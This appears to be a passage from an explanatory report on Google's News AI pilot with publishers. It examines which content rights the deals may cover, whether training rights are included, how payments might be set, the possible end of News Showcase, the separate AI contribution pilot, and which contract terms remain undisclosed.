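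Reach's chief executive, Piers North, said the company's archives, real-time reporting and local knowledge make it distinctive. According to Abu-Fadel, he added that such material is valuable to AI companies trying to set their products apart. His mention of the archives suggests that Google may want more than current news, but Reach did not say that Google will receive the archives. The announcement doesn't mention Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode.

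Google's partners have described other deals more precisely. In August 2025 the Australian news agency AAP (2025) announced that it would supply news to Google to make results in the Gemini app more useful. That identifies the product and suggests the use, which is probably grounding. Descriptions of the pilot may be vague simply because nobody can list the permissions for features that don't exist yet. The Financial Times's chief executive said in February that the paper did not know precisely where its deal would lead. Still, a publisher that grants rights for unknown features has to agree a price before it knows how its work will be used.

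The choice of words may also have a legal reason. Ponsford (2025), in *Google announces AI deals with publishers*, notes that Google's arrangements "don't talk about licensing", unlike the deals publishers have made with OpenAI and Microsoft. By October BNN Bloomberg had described publishers as joining the programme to license their content for generative AI features, but that was a journalist's description. In fair-use cases, American courts consider whether the copying harms a market for the original work. If Google openly paid for AI licences, publishers could cite those payments as evidence that such a market exists. Jason Kint of Digital Content Next told Ponsford that Google was trying to "bundle rights into larger deals" so that content licensing never gets a price of its own.

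### Which permissions could be in the bundle?

"Enhanced content rights" and the accompanying delivery terms could cover at least seven permissions. In the table below, "stated" means Google has publicly described the permission or a feature that depends on it. "Reported" means journalists have attributed the claim to unnamed sources.

| Permission | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Longer display | Stated | Google has said that it pays for extended display rights, without giving a length |
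| AI summaries | Stated | Google tests article overviews on participating publications' pages |
| Conversion to audio | Stated | Google tests audio briefings, though these may also draw on publications outside the pilot |
| Direct feeds | Stated | Google has said that it pays for "specialized delivery methods" |
| Paywalled or archived text | Unknown | North praised Reach's archives without saying that Google gets them |
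| Grounding | Reported | Ponsford, on offers to UK publishers |
| Training | Reported | The Information, on rights that could include it, and Ponsford, on offers to UK publishers |

Google has announced the summary and audio features but not what permission publishers give for them. It already writes AI summaries in Discover and Search without a contract for each article, so it may believe that it needs no permission to summarise. In that case, the contract would protect Google from a dispute. The contract could also settle practical details, such as the length of an overview, but no public statement covers these.

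Audio could involve more than one permission. In the first briefings, two AI hosts discussed the news in their own words. Having a synthetic voice read an entire article aloud would be a different use, and a publisher that sells its own audio edition might refuse that while allowing the briefings.

A direct feed delivers articles but doesn't by itself permit any use of them, so the contract has to set out what Google may do with the text. The feed is usually an API, which lets one company's computers request data from another's. A newspaper can use it to send the full text of a subscriber article, send corrections, and tell Google to take the article down. The contract terms matter for training because Google-Extended is a robots.txt rule, written for crawled pages. A publisher that relies on it would want the contract to apply it to articles sent through a feed as well.

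A contract could add most to what Google already has by covering paywalled and archived articles. Google has told UK lawmakers that it would pay for archives, according to Digiday's *The Rundown*. But a newspaper can grant only the rights it holds. Its archive may include agency reports, syndicated columns and freelance articles whose authors kept some of the rights, so even a contract for "all content" might not cover everything on the website.

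News publishers may be granting grounding rights through the pilot. Ponsford reported that, at least in the UK, the offers cover both grounding and AI Mode. Erickson listed a test of payments for content that helps ground AI answers separately from the News AI pilot, but he introduced that test with the words "Beyond news". It therefore seems to be meant for other kinds of website, and its separate listing doesn't necessarily mean that the pilot excludes grounding.

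Some publishers may also have sold part of this already. According to Erickson, Google's payments under Extended News Previews also cover display "in Search generative AI features". If a publication in that programme signed a pilot contract that mentioned AI Mode, the contract might partly repeat rights Google already holds.

### Does Google ask for training rights?

The claim that the rights could cover AI training first appeared on 25 June 2026 in The Information, a subscription news site that covers technology companies. Its reporter Ann Gehan wrote that Google had spent recent months pitching the pilot to publishers, offering them promotion in AI-powered article overviews. PYMNTS, which summarised the story, wrote that Google also wanted broad rights over how it uses participants' content, which could include training its AI models. The Information's story cited an unnamed source and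 also reported that publishers who stay out will eventually lose an annual fee they now get from Google.

"Could include" may mean that the contract lists training among the permitted uses, or that it contains only a general phrase, such as a right to use articles to develop and improve Google's products, which a lawyer could read as covering training. It may also mean that Google asked some publishers for training rights and not others. PYMNTS dropped the "could" and wrote in its headline that publishers must share content for AI training or lose their fees.

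In its response, Google neither confirmed nor denied that it had asked for training rights. In the statement PYMNTS quoted, a spokesperson said that people's news preferences are changing and that Google is working with many publishers to "explore how AI can drive more engaged audiences". The wording is close to that of the launch post.

In August, Ponsford went further and wrote without qualification that Google was offering most major UK news publishers confidential deals that include access to their content for AI training. He had spoken to at least two publishers about the offer. One credited Google with at least trying to establish a legal basis for AI scraping, the automated copying of web pages. In the questions it printed, Press Gazette did not ask Google directly about training. Google replied that the pilot explores how AI can help people "cut through information overload" and decide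 where to click.

Together, the two reports make it likely that Google has offered at least some publishers contracts broad enough to permit training. They appeared six weeks apart in different outlets, and Ponsford's gave more detail about the UK. But they may not be fully independent, since Ponsford did not say who told him about the training terms and could have relied partly on the earlier story. Both reports also describe what Google was offering, and a publisher with a strong position could have negotiated the training rights out before signing. The first partners signed months before either report. Google's silence adds little, because companies often give reporters a prepared statement instead of answering questions about confidential contracts.

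Google has reasons to request a training right that it says it doesn't need. Its argument that training on open web pages is fair use could fail in court, and it applies only in the United States. The argument also doesn't help with text that Google can't lawfully reach, or with articles whose publishers have opted out of training in the EU. Signed permission from a publisher would remove these risks for that publisher's articles.

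Google could get much of the protection of a training licence without one. According to Ponsford, the UK contracts are understood to include no-sue clauses, and a source he described as having close knowledge of Google called the arrangements "no-sue deals". The exact scope of the clauses is not public, but if they cover AI uses, a publisher can't sue Google over training it never agreed to.

### Did CNN sell training rights?

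Some coverage describes the CNN agreement as a training deal. Keys (2026) wrote in *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN* that CNN said Google would pay for access to CNN's content "to train AI programs and features". Four days later, the summary line of Katz's (2026) column *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?* described CNN as letting AI "train on its content in exchange for money".

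CNN's description of the deal doesn't support that wording. In its press release, CNN wrote that the rights enable experimental features, and its executive Sam Felix spoke of payment for the "delivery and use" of its intellectual property "in connection with AI products". Sicurella quoted a later passage, in which CNN said the agreement fits an AI strategy that "ensures the safeguarding of its intellectual property". None of these passages mentions training. In a news report on the day of the announcement, Katz likewise described payment for "expanded use" of CNN's journalism. In the opening of the later column, Katz wrote only that CNN would be paid when Google uses more of its reporting in AI products.

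The simplest explanation is that "train" was shorthand for any use of journalism by an AI company. Keys may have had other information from CNN, but the line credits the claim to CNN without quoting the company. The release doesn't rule out training. Training a model is arguably a use "in connection with AI products", and "safeguarding" could mean either that CNN withheld training rights or that it made sure it would be paid for them.

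Other reports use the verb "develop", which is harder to interpret. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) described payment for the use of articles "to develop new AI features". Newtalk's *Google推AI新聞計畫 CNN等400多家媒體授權內容* (2026), a Taiwanese article based on Reuters' reporting, likewise said publishers grant wider rights so that Google can develop such features.

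Google could develop an article overview without training a model. Its engineers could write instructions for an existing Gemini model, run it on 500 CNN articles and have people check the summaries for mistakes. If the summaries were poor, the engineers could fine-tune the model on good examples written by editors, which would be training, but only for that feature. Google could also add CNN's whole archive to the training data for the next general Gemini model. All three count as using CNN's journalism to develop AI features, and a publisher could reasonably accept the first and refuse the last.

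### One paywalled article under a narrow and a broad reading

Suppose a local newspaper that has joined the pilot publishes a 2,500-word investigation for subscribers. Its reporters have found that the school district overpaid a bus contractor by $400,000. Anyone can read the first two paragraphs, which mention only that the district's bus costs have risen faster than its neighbours'.

A narrow contract could cover only the features Google has announced for Google News, and only text that any visitor can read. A broad one could cover the full text and the archive in any Google product, and permit grounding and training. Both examples are hypothetical, and a real contract could fall anywhere in between.

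The first right covers how much of an article Google News can display. The narrow contract lets it show both free paragraphs instead of a line or two, while the broad one could let it show much more, in principle the entire investigation, to people who have never paid the newspaper. Few publishers would agree to that without a limit on length.

With the article overview, the difference depends less on length than on which text the model receives. If it gets only the two free paragraphs, readers can learn from the overview that bus costs have risen and that the newspaper has investigated why. If it gets all 2,500 words, an overview of the same length can reveal the $400,000 and the contractor's name, and many readers would then know the main finding without subscribing. A publisher worried about its paywall may therefore care more about the access clause than about the summary clause.

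The audio briefing works the same way. Under the narrow contract, the hosts can mention the investigation in a sentence or two and the app can show a button that links to it. The broad contract would let the hosts spend several minutes retelling it, including what the reporters learned from interviews. That might win the newspaper new listeners, but those listeners would have less reason to pay for the article.

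A direct feed could help the newspaper under either contract. If the reporters discover the next morning that the correct figure is $350,000, the newspaper could send Google the correction at once, and Google could rewrite its overview before more people see the wrong number. Under the narrow contract, the feed would carry only the headline and the free paragraphs, so any correction further down the article would stay on the newspaper's site. The broad contract would add the rest of the article and perhaps ten years of earlier articles about the district's buses, which Google could use to explain how the contractor won the work.

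If the newspaper lets Googlebot read subscriber articles, Google has all 2,500 words before anyone signs a contract, so the broad contract gives Google permission to use text it already has.

If a parent asks Gemini why the school buses cost so much, the narrow contract has no effect on the answer. Gemini might still give the $400,000 figure if a local radio station has repeated it on an open page, and it would probably link to the station. Under the broad contract, Gemini could retrieve the newspaper's own investigation and credit the newspaper. A newspaper whose findings other outlets quickly repeat may therefore lose little by granting grounding rights, and may gain some links. The rights are worth more when the work is hard for others to copy, and a newspaper that gives them away could lose subscribers.

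The last permission, which only the broad contract includes, is training. It would let Google add the investigation to the text it uses to build a future Gemini model. One article would hardly change the model, although thousands from the same newspaper might teach it something about the district. When the contract ends, the newspaper could require Google to delete every copy of the article, but deleting them would not change the trained model. The contract could also require Google to stop using that model, though Google would be very unlikely to agree.

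## What does Google pay for, and on what basis?

Google says it pays for rights to articles and for their delivery in the News AI pilot. It has not said how it calculates the payments, and no public report has established this. A fixed fee is the most likely basis, since Google's older news programmes appear to pay that way, but the evidence is indirect.

### What Google says it is buying

In a June post, Erickson named enhanced content rights and specialised delivery methods. In October, MediaPost reported that Google acknowledged paying for the "delivery and use" of content to develop AI features. Google is therefore paying for permission to use articles and for the work of supplying them.

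To send Google a direct feed, the local newspaper's developers would have to connect its publishing system to Google's, label each article with its author, date and topic, and pass on corrections. Google could reasonably pay for this work even if anyone can read the articles online.

Google's *Partnerships to improve our AI products* lists other things that content partners supply, including closed and offline datasets, additional metadata, and real-time facts for verification. Because Google pays partners to supply material, it can pay a newspaper for a feed without accepting that it owes anything for the same articles on the open web.

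Google has not described the pilot's money as payment for training or for its past use of articles. It also has not offered to compensate publishers for the visits they lose when readers stop at an AI summary. A payment for rights, unlike compensation for lost visits, does not have to rise as a publisher's traffic falls. If the UK contracts contain the no-sue clauses that Ponsford reported, part of the fee may pay for legal protection, but Google has published no breakdown.

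### Four ways to set the amount

A fixed fee is a set sum for a set period, however often Google uses the articles. With a fee of $24,000 a year, the local newspaper would get $2,000 every month, whether Google showed its article overviews ten times or a million. The newspaper could plan its budget around the money and wouldn't need to check usage figures. But it would earn nothing extra in the month when its bus investigation drew a huge audience to Google News.

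With a fee per use, Google might pay one cent each time it showed an overview. The newspaper would then earn $1,500 for 150,000 displays in an ordinary month and $4,000 for 400,000 displays in the month of the investigation. The contract would have to define a use, including whether it counts if someone hears ten seconds of an audio briefing and skips to the next story. Only Google would have a record of how much that person heard.

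Under a revenue share, Google would pay the publisher a percentage of what a product earns. If advertisements beside the newspaper's overviews brought in $10,000 a month and the newspaper's share was 20 per cent, it would get $2,000, or nothing if Google showed no advertisements there. The payment is harder to calculate when an AI answer is based on six websites, because somebody has to decide how to divide the income among them. In October 2024, Google began showing advertisements in AI Overviews to people using its mobile app in the United States. A Google spokesperson said then that the company would not share this revenue with the publishers it cited, according to Fortune (2024).

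Payment for measured contribution depends on how much an article helped to produce an answer. An AI system may retrieve ten articles and take nearly everything it writes from one of them. If Google judged that a newspaper had contributed significantly to 3,000 answers in a month and paid 40 cents for each, the newspaper would earn $1,200. Contribution is harder for a publisher to understand than a count of displays, because it is an estimate that depends on Google's method. Google uses this basis in its AI contribution pilot, a separate test. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes the pilot from screenshots and industry sources.

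None of the public accounts of the News AI pilot identifies which of these it uses, and BNN Bloomberg reported in October that the financial terms were undisclosed. There are three reasons to expect a fixed fee. First, Google's older programmes seem to work this way. *The Extended News Previews Program*, a help page for European publishers, describes a fixed annual amount, and PYMNTS mentioned an annual fee for articles in Google News. Second, the pilot's features are experiments with audiences of unknown size, so a fee per use might have paid the early partners very little. Third, Google already has another programme for testing payment by contribution.

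Google could still pay CNN on a different basis from a small outlet like Oil City News, or combine a fixed fee with a bonus for heavy use. Davies and Guaglione also wrote in September that Google had avoided the large lump-sum licences that OpenAI and others have signed with major publishers. Any fixed fees may therefore be modest, though their article appeared a month before CNN announced its agreement.

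### News Showcase and its reported end

Google launched News Showcase in October 2020, committing $1 billion, after years of conflict with European publishers over extracts. Fortune (2020) reported that the German publisher Axel Springer had pushed for a 2013 law requiring companies such as Google to pay for extracts. Google responded by showing only headlines. Traffic to Springer's sites fell so sharply that Springer gave Google a temporary licence to use extracts again. Google closed Google News in Spain, where a stricter law forced publishers to seek fees.

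Showcase allowed Google to pay publishers for something other than ordinary extracts. Google pays them to choose stories and arrange them in panels, and to let readers open selected paywalled articles. The local newspaper could, for instance, put its bus investigation in a panel, where people without a subscription could read it. In December 2025 Ponsford wrote that Google had distributed at least $1 billion through the programme. He said the money was notionally for visibility in Google News, but that many saw it as a way to win goodwill or as lobbying.

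The programme has grown from more than 2,300 publications in 22 countries in June 2023, by Google's count, to more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries three years later, by Erickson's. Dividing $1 billion by 2,800 gives an average of about $357,000 per partner over the life of the programme. The average is a poor guide to any one contract, since partners differ greatly in size, many joined late, and Google may have paid more than $1 billion by now.

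The Information's June 2026 story suggested that these payments would stop. As PYMNTS summarised it, Google plans to end a programme that pays publishers an annual fee to feature their articles in Google News, and publishers that refuse to join the pilot will eventually lose this fee. PYMNTS did not name the programme, but the description fits Showcase much better than Google's other known payments, such as Extended News Previews, which pays for extracts in Search.

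The claim that Google will close Showcase comes from one unnamed source and includes no closing date. In response, Google talked about expanding its partnerships and didn't mention the fee. In the same month, Erickson listed Showcase among the existing programmes that the pilot "builds on", which is compatible with Google closing it later. Jason Kint's claim that every UK Showcase partner was getting an offer also fits a plan to replace Showcase with the pilot. The closure is plausible, but no confirmation or denial from Google had surfaced by early December 2026.

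If Google closes Showcase, it will have to decide what to offer partners outside the pilot. Even if all of the roughly 400 publications in the pilot came from Showcase, about 2,400 partners would remain, assuming Google counts partners and publications the same way. Erickson forecast more growth in 2027, so Google may intend to move the remaining partners over gradually. If it closed Showcase sooner, publishers that had never received an offer could lose their fees along with those that had refused one.

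The closure would also affect how much of the pilot's money is new. Suppose Showcase pays the local newspaper $40,000 a year and Google offers $50,000 a year for the pilot. The newspaper's income would rise by only $10,000 if it signed, but fall by $40,000 if it refused. Google would get the enhanced rights for an extra $10,000 a year. If it offered $40,000, it would pay nothing extra for them, although the newspaper might no longer have to prepare Showcase panels.

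### Google's other payments to publishers

The pilot and Showcase are two of at least six arrangements through which Google gets content from publishers or pays them to use it. Together, these arrangements cover far more publishers than the pilot alone. In December 2025 Google said it had formed commercial partnerships with more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers over the previous few years.

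| Arrangement | What Google obtains or pays for | Who takes part | Basis of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| News AI pilot | Enhanced content rights and delivery | More than 400 news publications | Not public, probably a fixed fee |
| News Showcase | Curated story panels and access to some paywalled articles | More than 2,800 partners in 33 countries | Annual fee, according to PYMNTS's summary of an unnamed source's account |
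| Extended News Previews | Extracts and thumbnails in Search, including its AI features | More than 5,500 European publications | Fixed annual amount in monthly instalments, according to Google |
| Gemini news feeds | Real-time information for the Gemini app | News organisations including the Associated Press, Estadão, Antara and Yonhap | Not public |
| Purchases of non-public content | Access to specialised material and its delivery | Content providers, including suppliers of creative and educational material | Not public |
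| AI contribution pilot | Significant contributions to AI answers | About 100 publishers, according to unnamed sources | Measured contribution, by a formula Google has not explained |

Google has explained Extended News Previews in the most detail. Under this programme, it pays for thumbnail images and for extracts longer than the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets it show without permission. Google pays an annual amount in equal monthly instalments, regardless of how many people see or click on an extract. A newspaper due €12,000 a year would normally receive €1,000 a month. If it signed 73 days after the start of the payment year, Google would reduce that year's total by a fifth, to €9,600.

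The help page does not explain why Google arrives at €12,000 for one newspaper and a different sum for another. According to the page, a publication that declines can stay in Search without payment. One that signs through Search Console can typically leave with 30 days' notice, and can limit the extracts from individual pages while the agreement runs. Google has not published similar terms for the News AI pilot.

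The news feeds for the Gemini app have the narrower purpose of supplying current information for the chatbot's answers, such as election results on the night of the vote. Google calls its suppliers partners but gives no price or method of payment. In Google's *Working with The Associated Press to provide fresh results*, an AP executive welcomed Google's recognition of the agency's journalism "in the development of its generative AI products". That phrase, like similar ones in the pilot's announcements, leaves unclear whether the agreement covers training as well as current results.

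News agencies may find such deals easier to accept than newspapers. Agencies make much of their money by selling articles to other organisations, so Google can be one more customer. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions has to consider whether readers who get its news from Gemini will still subscribe.

Google also buys material that is not on the open web. Erickson described deals for specialised content, including creative and educational work, to improve a variety of products. On its partnerships page, Google lists science, mathematics and learning as priorities and says it has formed hundreds of new partnerships with content providers in the past few years. It also says there that it looks for data that will improve its models. Google acknowledges this purpose for closed datasets, but in its public statements about the News AI pilot it mentions only features and audiences.

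### How the AI contribution pilot works

The News AI pilot and the AI contribution pilot are separate tests in which Google pays publishers in connection with AI. In the News AI pilot, a news publisher grants Google extra rights under a commercial agreement. Websites join the AI contribution pilot through Search Console and earn money only when Google judges that their content contributed to an answer. News publishers can take part in the contribution pilot, but Davies and Guaglione found that it had spread far beyond them and appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones.

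The first public sign of the pilot came in April 2026, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026) noted links to it in Google's support documents. Search Engine Roundtable guessed that the pilot was a report on how often AI answers cite a site. In September, Davies and Guaglione revealed that it involved payments. Google confirmed to them that it was running an early test of how best to reward high-quality content, in addition to the traffic and tools it already provides.

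Google approaches a publisher, which can then opt in. A panel labelled "AI contribution" appears in the publisher's Search Console account, showing monthly earnings and some history. When Davies and Guaglione described the panel, it did not show in detail how Google calculated the earnings. For example, a newspaper could see that it had earned $180 in September, but not that $150 of this came from its articles on school buses.

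Google pays for content used in answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app. It pays only for content that contributes significantly while the AI is creating an answer, according to Google's help document, quoted in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026). Google may also use web pages afterwards to confirm facts or provide links, but it does not pay for those uses.

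A newspaper can't work out how much Google owes it by counting its links in AI answers. Suppose a parent asks Gemini why the school district's bus costs have risen. If Gemini bases most of its answer on the local newspaper's investigation, the newspaper could earn something. But if Gemini writes the answer from a radio station's report and uses the newspaper's article only to check the total, the newspaper would earn nothing from the pilot, even if the answer links to its article.

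The pilot also does not pay publishers specifically for lost clicks. *Google pays some news publishers as AI-generated results dominate search* (Keys, 2026) cites July figures from Advanced Web Ranking, which tracks search results. The top ordinary result received 20.02 per cent of clicks when there was no AI Overview and 9.69 per cent when one appeared above it. Some of this gap may exist because the searches that produce AI Overviews differ from those that do not. But a site just below an AI Overview can lose visits without having contributed to the answer, and the pilot would pay it nothing for them.

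Google has not published the formula it uses to calculate payments for contributions. It could pay more for an answer about mortgages than for one about football, because advertisers pay more to reach people looking for a mortgage, but this is speculation. Some participants told The Information that they had no idea how Google calculated their payments, which rose and fell from month to month without explanation. An executive at one participating publisher said Google seemed to be testing a deal in which it uses the content and decides for itself what the content is worth. Others hoped to learn from the pilot what content is valuable to Google's AI and to adapt their work accordingly.

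The Information, as quoted by Schwartz, reported that one early participant earns more than $1 million a year. Another had earned about $50,000 to $60,000 since joining a few months earlier and considered this a small part of its business. Smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months. These figures come from participants and people familiar with the programme, and Google has not confirmed them.

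The 0.1 per cent in the headline of Schwartz's article compares Google's payments with sites' own advertising revenue. Several small to mid-sized sites received payments equal to less than 0.1 per cent of that revenue, so a site with $1 million a year in advertising income would get under $1,000 a year. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Pilot Pays Some Sites Under 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, made clearer that this applied only to some participants. The publisher earning $1 million a year from the pilot gets a larger share of its income from it. No report has shown that Google sets anyone's payment as a percentage of advertising revenue.

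The number of participants is also approximate. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* attributed its figure to people familiar with the tests. Two weeks earlier, Davies and Guaglione had learned that Google had approached at least dozens of publishers, but they could not get a final count. The two reports are compatible, especially since some of those publishers may have declined.

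Publishers can leave the AI contribution pilot at any time, according to Davies and Guaglione, but leaving probably ends only the payments. The pilot's opt-out is different from the controls over AI Overviews and Gemini, so a newspaper that left because it earned too little would presumably also have to use those controls to stop Google from using its articles in AI answers.

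## Which contract terms are public, and which are undisclosed?

Google and its partners have disclosed some participants' names and a general description of the rights. Most other terms are unknown or come from press reports based on unnamed sources. Many of the reported details come from one article, Ponsford's August account of the offers to British publishers, and contracts in other countries may differ.

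| Term | Status | What is known | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Partly public | Some names, and a total of at least 400 publications | Google and publishers |
| Rights | Public in outline | "Enhanced content rights", undefined | Google, Reach and CNN |
| Products covered | Partly public | Google News. Gemini and AI Mode are reported | Google. PYMNTS and Ponsford for the reports |
| Training | Reported | Some offers may include it | PYMNTS and Ponsford |
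| Price | Reported | Single-figure millions a year for the Guardian and Financial Times | Ponsford |
| Payment basis | Undisclosed | Probably a fixed fee | Inference from older programmes |
| Length | Public for CNN, reported for the UK | "Multi-year" for CNN, two years in the UK | CNN and Ponsford |
| Exclusivity | Undisclosed | Partners also deal with other AI companies | Inference from those deals |
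| Exit | Reported | 90 days' notice | An unnamed UK publisher |
| Use of content after exit | Undisclosed | Nothing | No one |
| Reporting of usage | Undisclosed | Nothing | No one |
| Editorial control | Undisclosed | Google promises attribution and links | Google |
| Liability for errors | Undisclosed | No-sue clauses of unknown scope | Ponsford |

The price in the table is the only one that has become public. Ponsford did not say where it came from, or whether the millions are for each newspaper or for both combined. He also wrote that national publishers and the bigger regional groups had been getting more than £1 million a year from News Showcase, so some of the new fee may only replace that money. Google gave no amounts when Press Gazette asked how much it pays.

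### How long is a pilot?

CNN describes its agreement as "multi-year" in its press release, and Ponsford understands that the British deals run for two years. Pilots are usually short, so the word "pilot" may describe the features more than the contracts. Google could drop the audio briefings after six months while CNN's agreement continued. Whether Google would still owe CNN the same amount depends on whether the contract ties the fee to particular features.

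The contract length also determines when publishers can bargain again. If the first partners signed for two years, their contracts will end around December 2027. By then Google should have introduced the page-by-page controls that the British regulator has ordered, and these could strengthen publishers' position. An adviser to major publishers was more pessimistic, telling Ponsford that in two years Google could have "completely won the consumer AI market" and would no longer have to pay.

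### Can partners sell to other AI companies?

Google's contracts probably don't stop publishers from making deals with its competitors. The best evidence is that Folha de S. Paulo, a Brazilian newspaper that Google named as a partner in December 2025, had settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal by June 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*).

Other partners had sold rights to other companies before their Google deals became public. The Financial Times had licensed its archive to OpenAI and allowed training on it, according to *OpenAI Licenses News Archives*. Reach announced in March 2026 that Amazon could use its articles in the Nova AI model and the Alexa assistant (Tobitt 2026, *Reach moves away from 'volume' as traffic, revenue and share price plunge*). CNN was already working with Meta, whose chatbot uses CNN's reporting to answer questions about the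 news, and FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consulting arm, also lists a Meta deal for El País. These deals mainly show that the earlier buyers had not demanded exclusivity, but they also mean that Google could not have bought exclusive rights to uses its partners had already sold. When CNN joined, it said it was still in discussions with other companies, according to BNN Bloomberg.

Google could still have asked for something narrower, such as exclusive rights to AI-made audio. A local newspaper that agreed could license its articles for use in a rival's chatbot but not in a rival's AI-made audio.

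### What happens when a publisher leaves?

One major British publisher told Ponsford that it planned to sign and could leave with 90 days' notice. That exit right makes a two-year contract less risky for the publisher. But if Google can also leave with 90 days' notice, the publisher can count on only about three months of income, or roughly $5,900 for a local newspaper with a fee of $24,000 a year.

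Content licences normally state who can end the agreement, how much notice they must give, and whether one side can leave immediately if the other breaks the terms. The 90-day notice period reported for the News AI pilot is longer than Google typically asks for in Extended News Previews or the AI contribution pilot.

A publisher considering leaving the pilot would also want to know whether it could return to News Showcase. In August, Google told Press Gazette that it continued to "renew Showcase agreements". This makes an early end to Showcase less likely than PYMNTS's June summary of The Information's story suggested, but it doesn't rule out a later closure.

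An ordinary licence also requires the buyer to stop using the work when the agreement ends, and often to delete its copies. Under the pilot, Google might hold articles from a direct feed, overviews it has already written, and examples it uses to test new features. The contract would need to cover all of these, as well as any model Google had trained on the articles. Publishers negotiating AI deals have asked what rights they keep when a deal ends, according to a Digiday report. A no-sue clause could also outlast the contract, preventing a publisher that had left the pilot from suing over what Google did while the publisher was in it.

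### How would a publisher know what Google had used?

A company that pays for content by use normally sends the owner regular usage statements, which the owner can often have an accountant check. Amazon's payments to Reach depend on usage, so their agreement must involve some way of counting it. With a fixed fee, usage doesn't change the payment, but a publisher still needs the count when the contract comes up for renewal.

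Suppose Google offers the local newspaper another two years at $24,000 a year. Google paid 40 cents per display if it showed the newspaper's overviews 60,000 times last year, but only about 1.3 cents if it showed them 1.8 million times. In the second case, the newspaper has a good argument for a higher fee. Without the figures, it can't tell which price is closer to what Google paid. Google should also count overviews separately from audio briefings, and displays separately from clicks, because each affects the newspaper's business differently.

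The British regulator's June order requires better reporting on how publishers' content appears in AI-generated search results, according to Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*. But the order may not apply to the pilot's known features, because they are in Google News.

Madhav Chinnappa, who helped manage Google's publisher partnerships for 13 years, told Ponsford that publishers could get usage information without relying on AI companies. He suggested that they jointly block crawlers and sell access to articles through an API they control. The publishers would then have a record of each request. The local newspaper could see that Google had fetched its bus investigation 40 times, but not that 200,000 people had read the overview Google wrote from it.

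### Who corrects an error, and who pays for it?

A licence to republish articles often forbids the buyer to change the text without permission and requires it to correct or remove an article when the publisher asks. An AI overview rewrites the article, so a ban on changes would rule out the feature. A right to quick corrections would matter more. It could include a deadline, such as two hours for a serious mistake, and a contact at Google. Some publishers also want influence while AI products are being built. Salamon, of the media company TMB, told Digiday that an ideal partnership would give TMB a say in how that is done.

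Google has not said whether the contracts require the attribution and links it has promised, or what a publisher can do if a link is missing.

The liability terms determine who pays if an error leads to a lawsuit. In an ordinary licence, the publisher promises that its article is lawful and often agrees to cover the buyer's costs if it isn't, while the buyer is responsible for any changes it makes. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a school district overpaid a bus contractor by $400,000, and Google's overview says the contractor stole the money. The contractor might sue both Google and the newspaper, because the accusation appears on the newspaper's Google News page.

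Under the ordinary arrangement, Google would pay, because the article was correct. But if the contract made the newspaper responsible for all "claims arising from its content", Google could argue that the newspaper should pay. A broad no-sue clause might also prevent the newspaper from recovering its legal costs from Google. The public reports don't show whether the pilot's contracts contain either clause. A small publisher should probably look for both before it negotiates the fee, because one defamation case could cost far more than $24,000.

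### Why do the terms stay secret?

The simplest reason for the secrecy is that, as Ponsford understands it, the contracts include non-disclosure agreements, which bar publishers from revealing the terms. Secrecy is also common in this market. The Financial Times and OpenAI disclosed neither the value nor the length of their deal.

Google has also withheld details of its plans from the beginning. When Bloomberg's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025) described the first talks, Google said it was exploring new partnerships but would not share details of specific plans or conversations. Tobitt reported that Google has been testing different kinds of deal, so each publisher could negotiate different terms, leaving no standard contract to publish.

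Google has also rejected a standard licence for news. When a podcast host asked whether Google would pursue one, Nick Fox, its senior vice-president for knowledge and information, said "The short answer is no". Briefly's *Google's search chief rejects this strategy for licensing news content*, a summary of a ZDNET article, adds that Google saw traffic and links as the main way of working with publishers.

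Still, individual negotiation can't fully explain the secrecy. Ponsford understands that Google makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, which suggests that much of the wording is the same for many publishers. Google could publish that wording and keep each price private, much as it does for Extended News Previews.

Secrecy helps Google keep its costs down. If Google paid one newspaper £60,000 and offered a similar one £40,000, the second would have no easy way to find out and ask for more. Comparing offers is also risky, because competition law can penalise rival publishers for exchanging confidential prices. Buttle (2025) argued in *Google's AI deals repeat Showcase playbook* that Google was using the contracts to secure access to articles before regulators could force it to offer better terms. Secrecy would help with this too, since critics can't easily show that a price is unfair without knowing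 it.

Some publishers also benefit from secrecy. One that has negotiated an unusually high fee might not want Google's other partners to demand the same, and one that has accepted a low fee wouldn't want OpenAI or Amazon to use it as a starting point. Publishers may also want to avoid questions from freelance writers about whether they will get a share. Secrecy probably hurts small newsrooms most, because they have few other offers to compare and can't afford lawyers who have seen many AI contracts. SPUR, a British coalition of publishers that does not include Reach, is trying to agree shared standards for AI licensing. Small newsrooms could use these standards to decide which clauses to ask for, even if all the prices stayed secret.

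### Where could the terms surface?

Reach is a listed company and has to publish accounts, but its latest half-year results could not identify any income from Google's AI deal, because they cover the six months to 30 June 2026 and Reach announced the deal in October. InPublishing's *Reach announces half year results* (2026) gives total revenue of £232.9 million, including £54.2 million from digital business, but no separate figure for AI licensing. Chief executive Piers North told Tobitt that AI licensing was starting to bring in a small amount of revenue. This then included the Amazon deal, a deal with a financial services business, and small payments through marketplaces such as Tollbit, where AI companies pay for each use of an article.

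Reach's full-year results for 2026 will be the first that could include money from the October agreement, and only for about 11 weeks. They may not show it separately, because Reach groups partnerships with subscriptions, affiliate income and online sales under "diversified revenues", which grew by 2.5 per cent in the first half of 2026. If Google paid Reach a hypothetical £4 million a year, the £2 million for six months would equal less than 4 per cent of Reach's digital revenue in the first half of 2026.

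International accounting rules require listed companies to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10 per cent of their revenue. For Reach, that threshold is more than £40 million a year, far above the single-figure millions Ponsford reported for the Guardian and the Financial Times. CNN's fee will be even harder to find, because CNN now belongs to Paramount Skydance, a much larger media group. American non-profit newsrooms such as the Texas Tribune file public annual tax returns, and a small newsroom's return might show a jump in licensing income. No accounts or results statement giving a figure for the pilot had surfaced by early December 2026.

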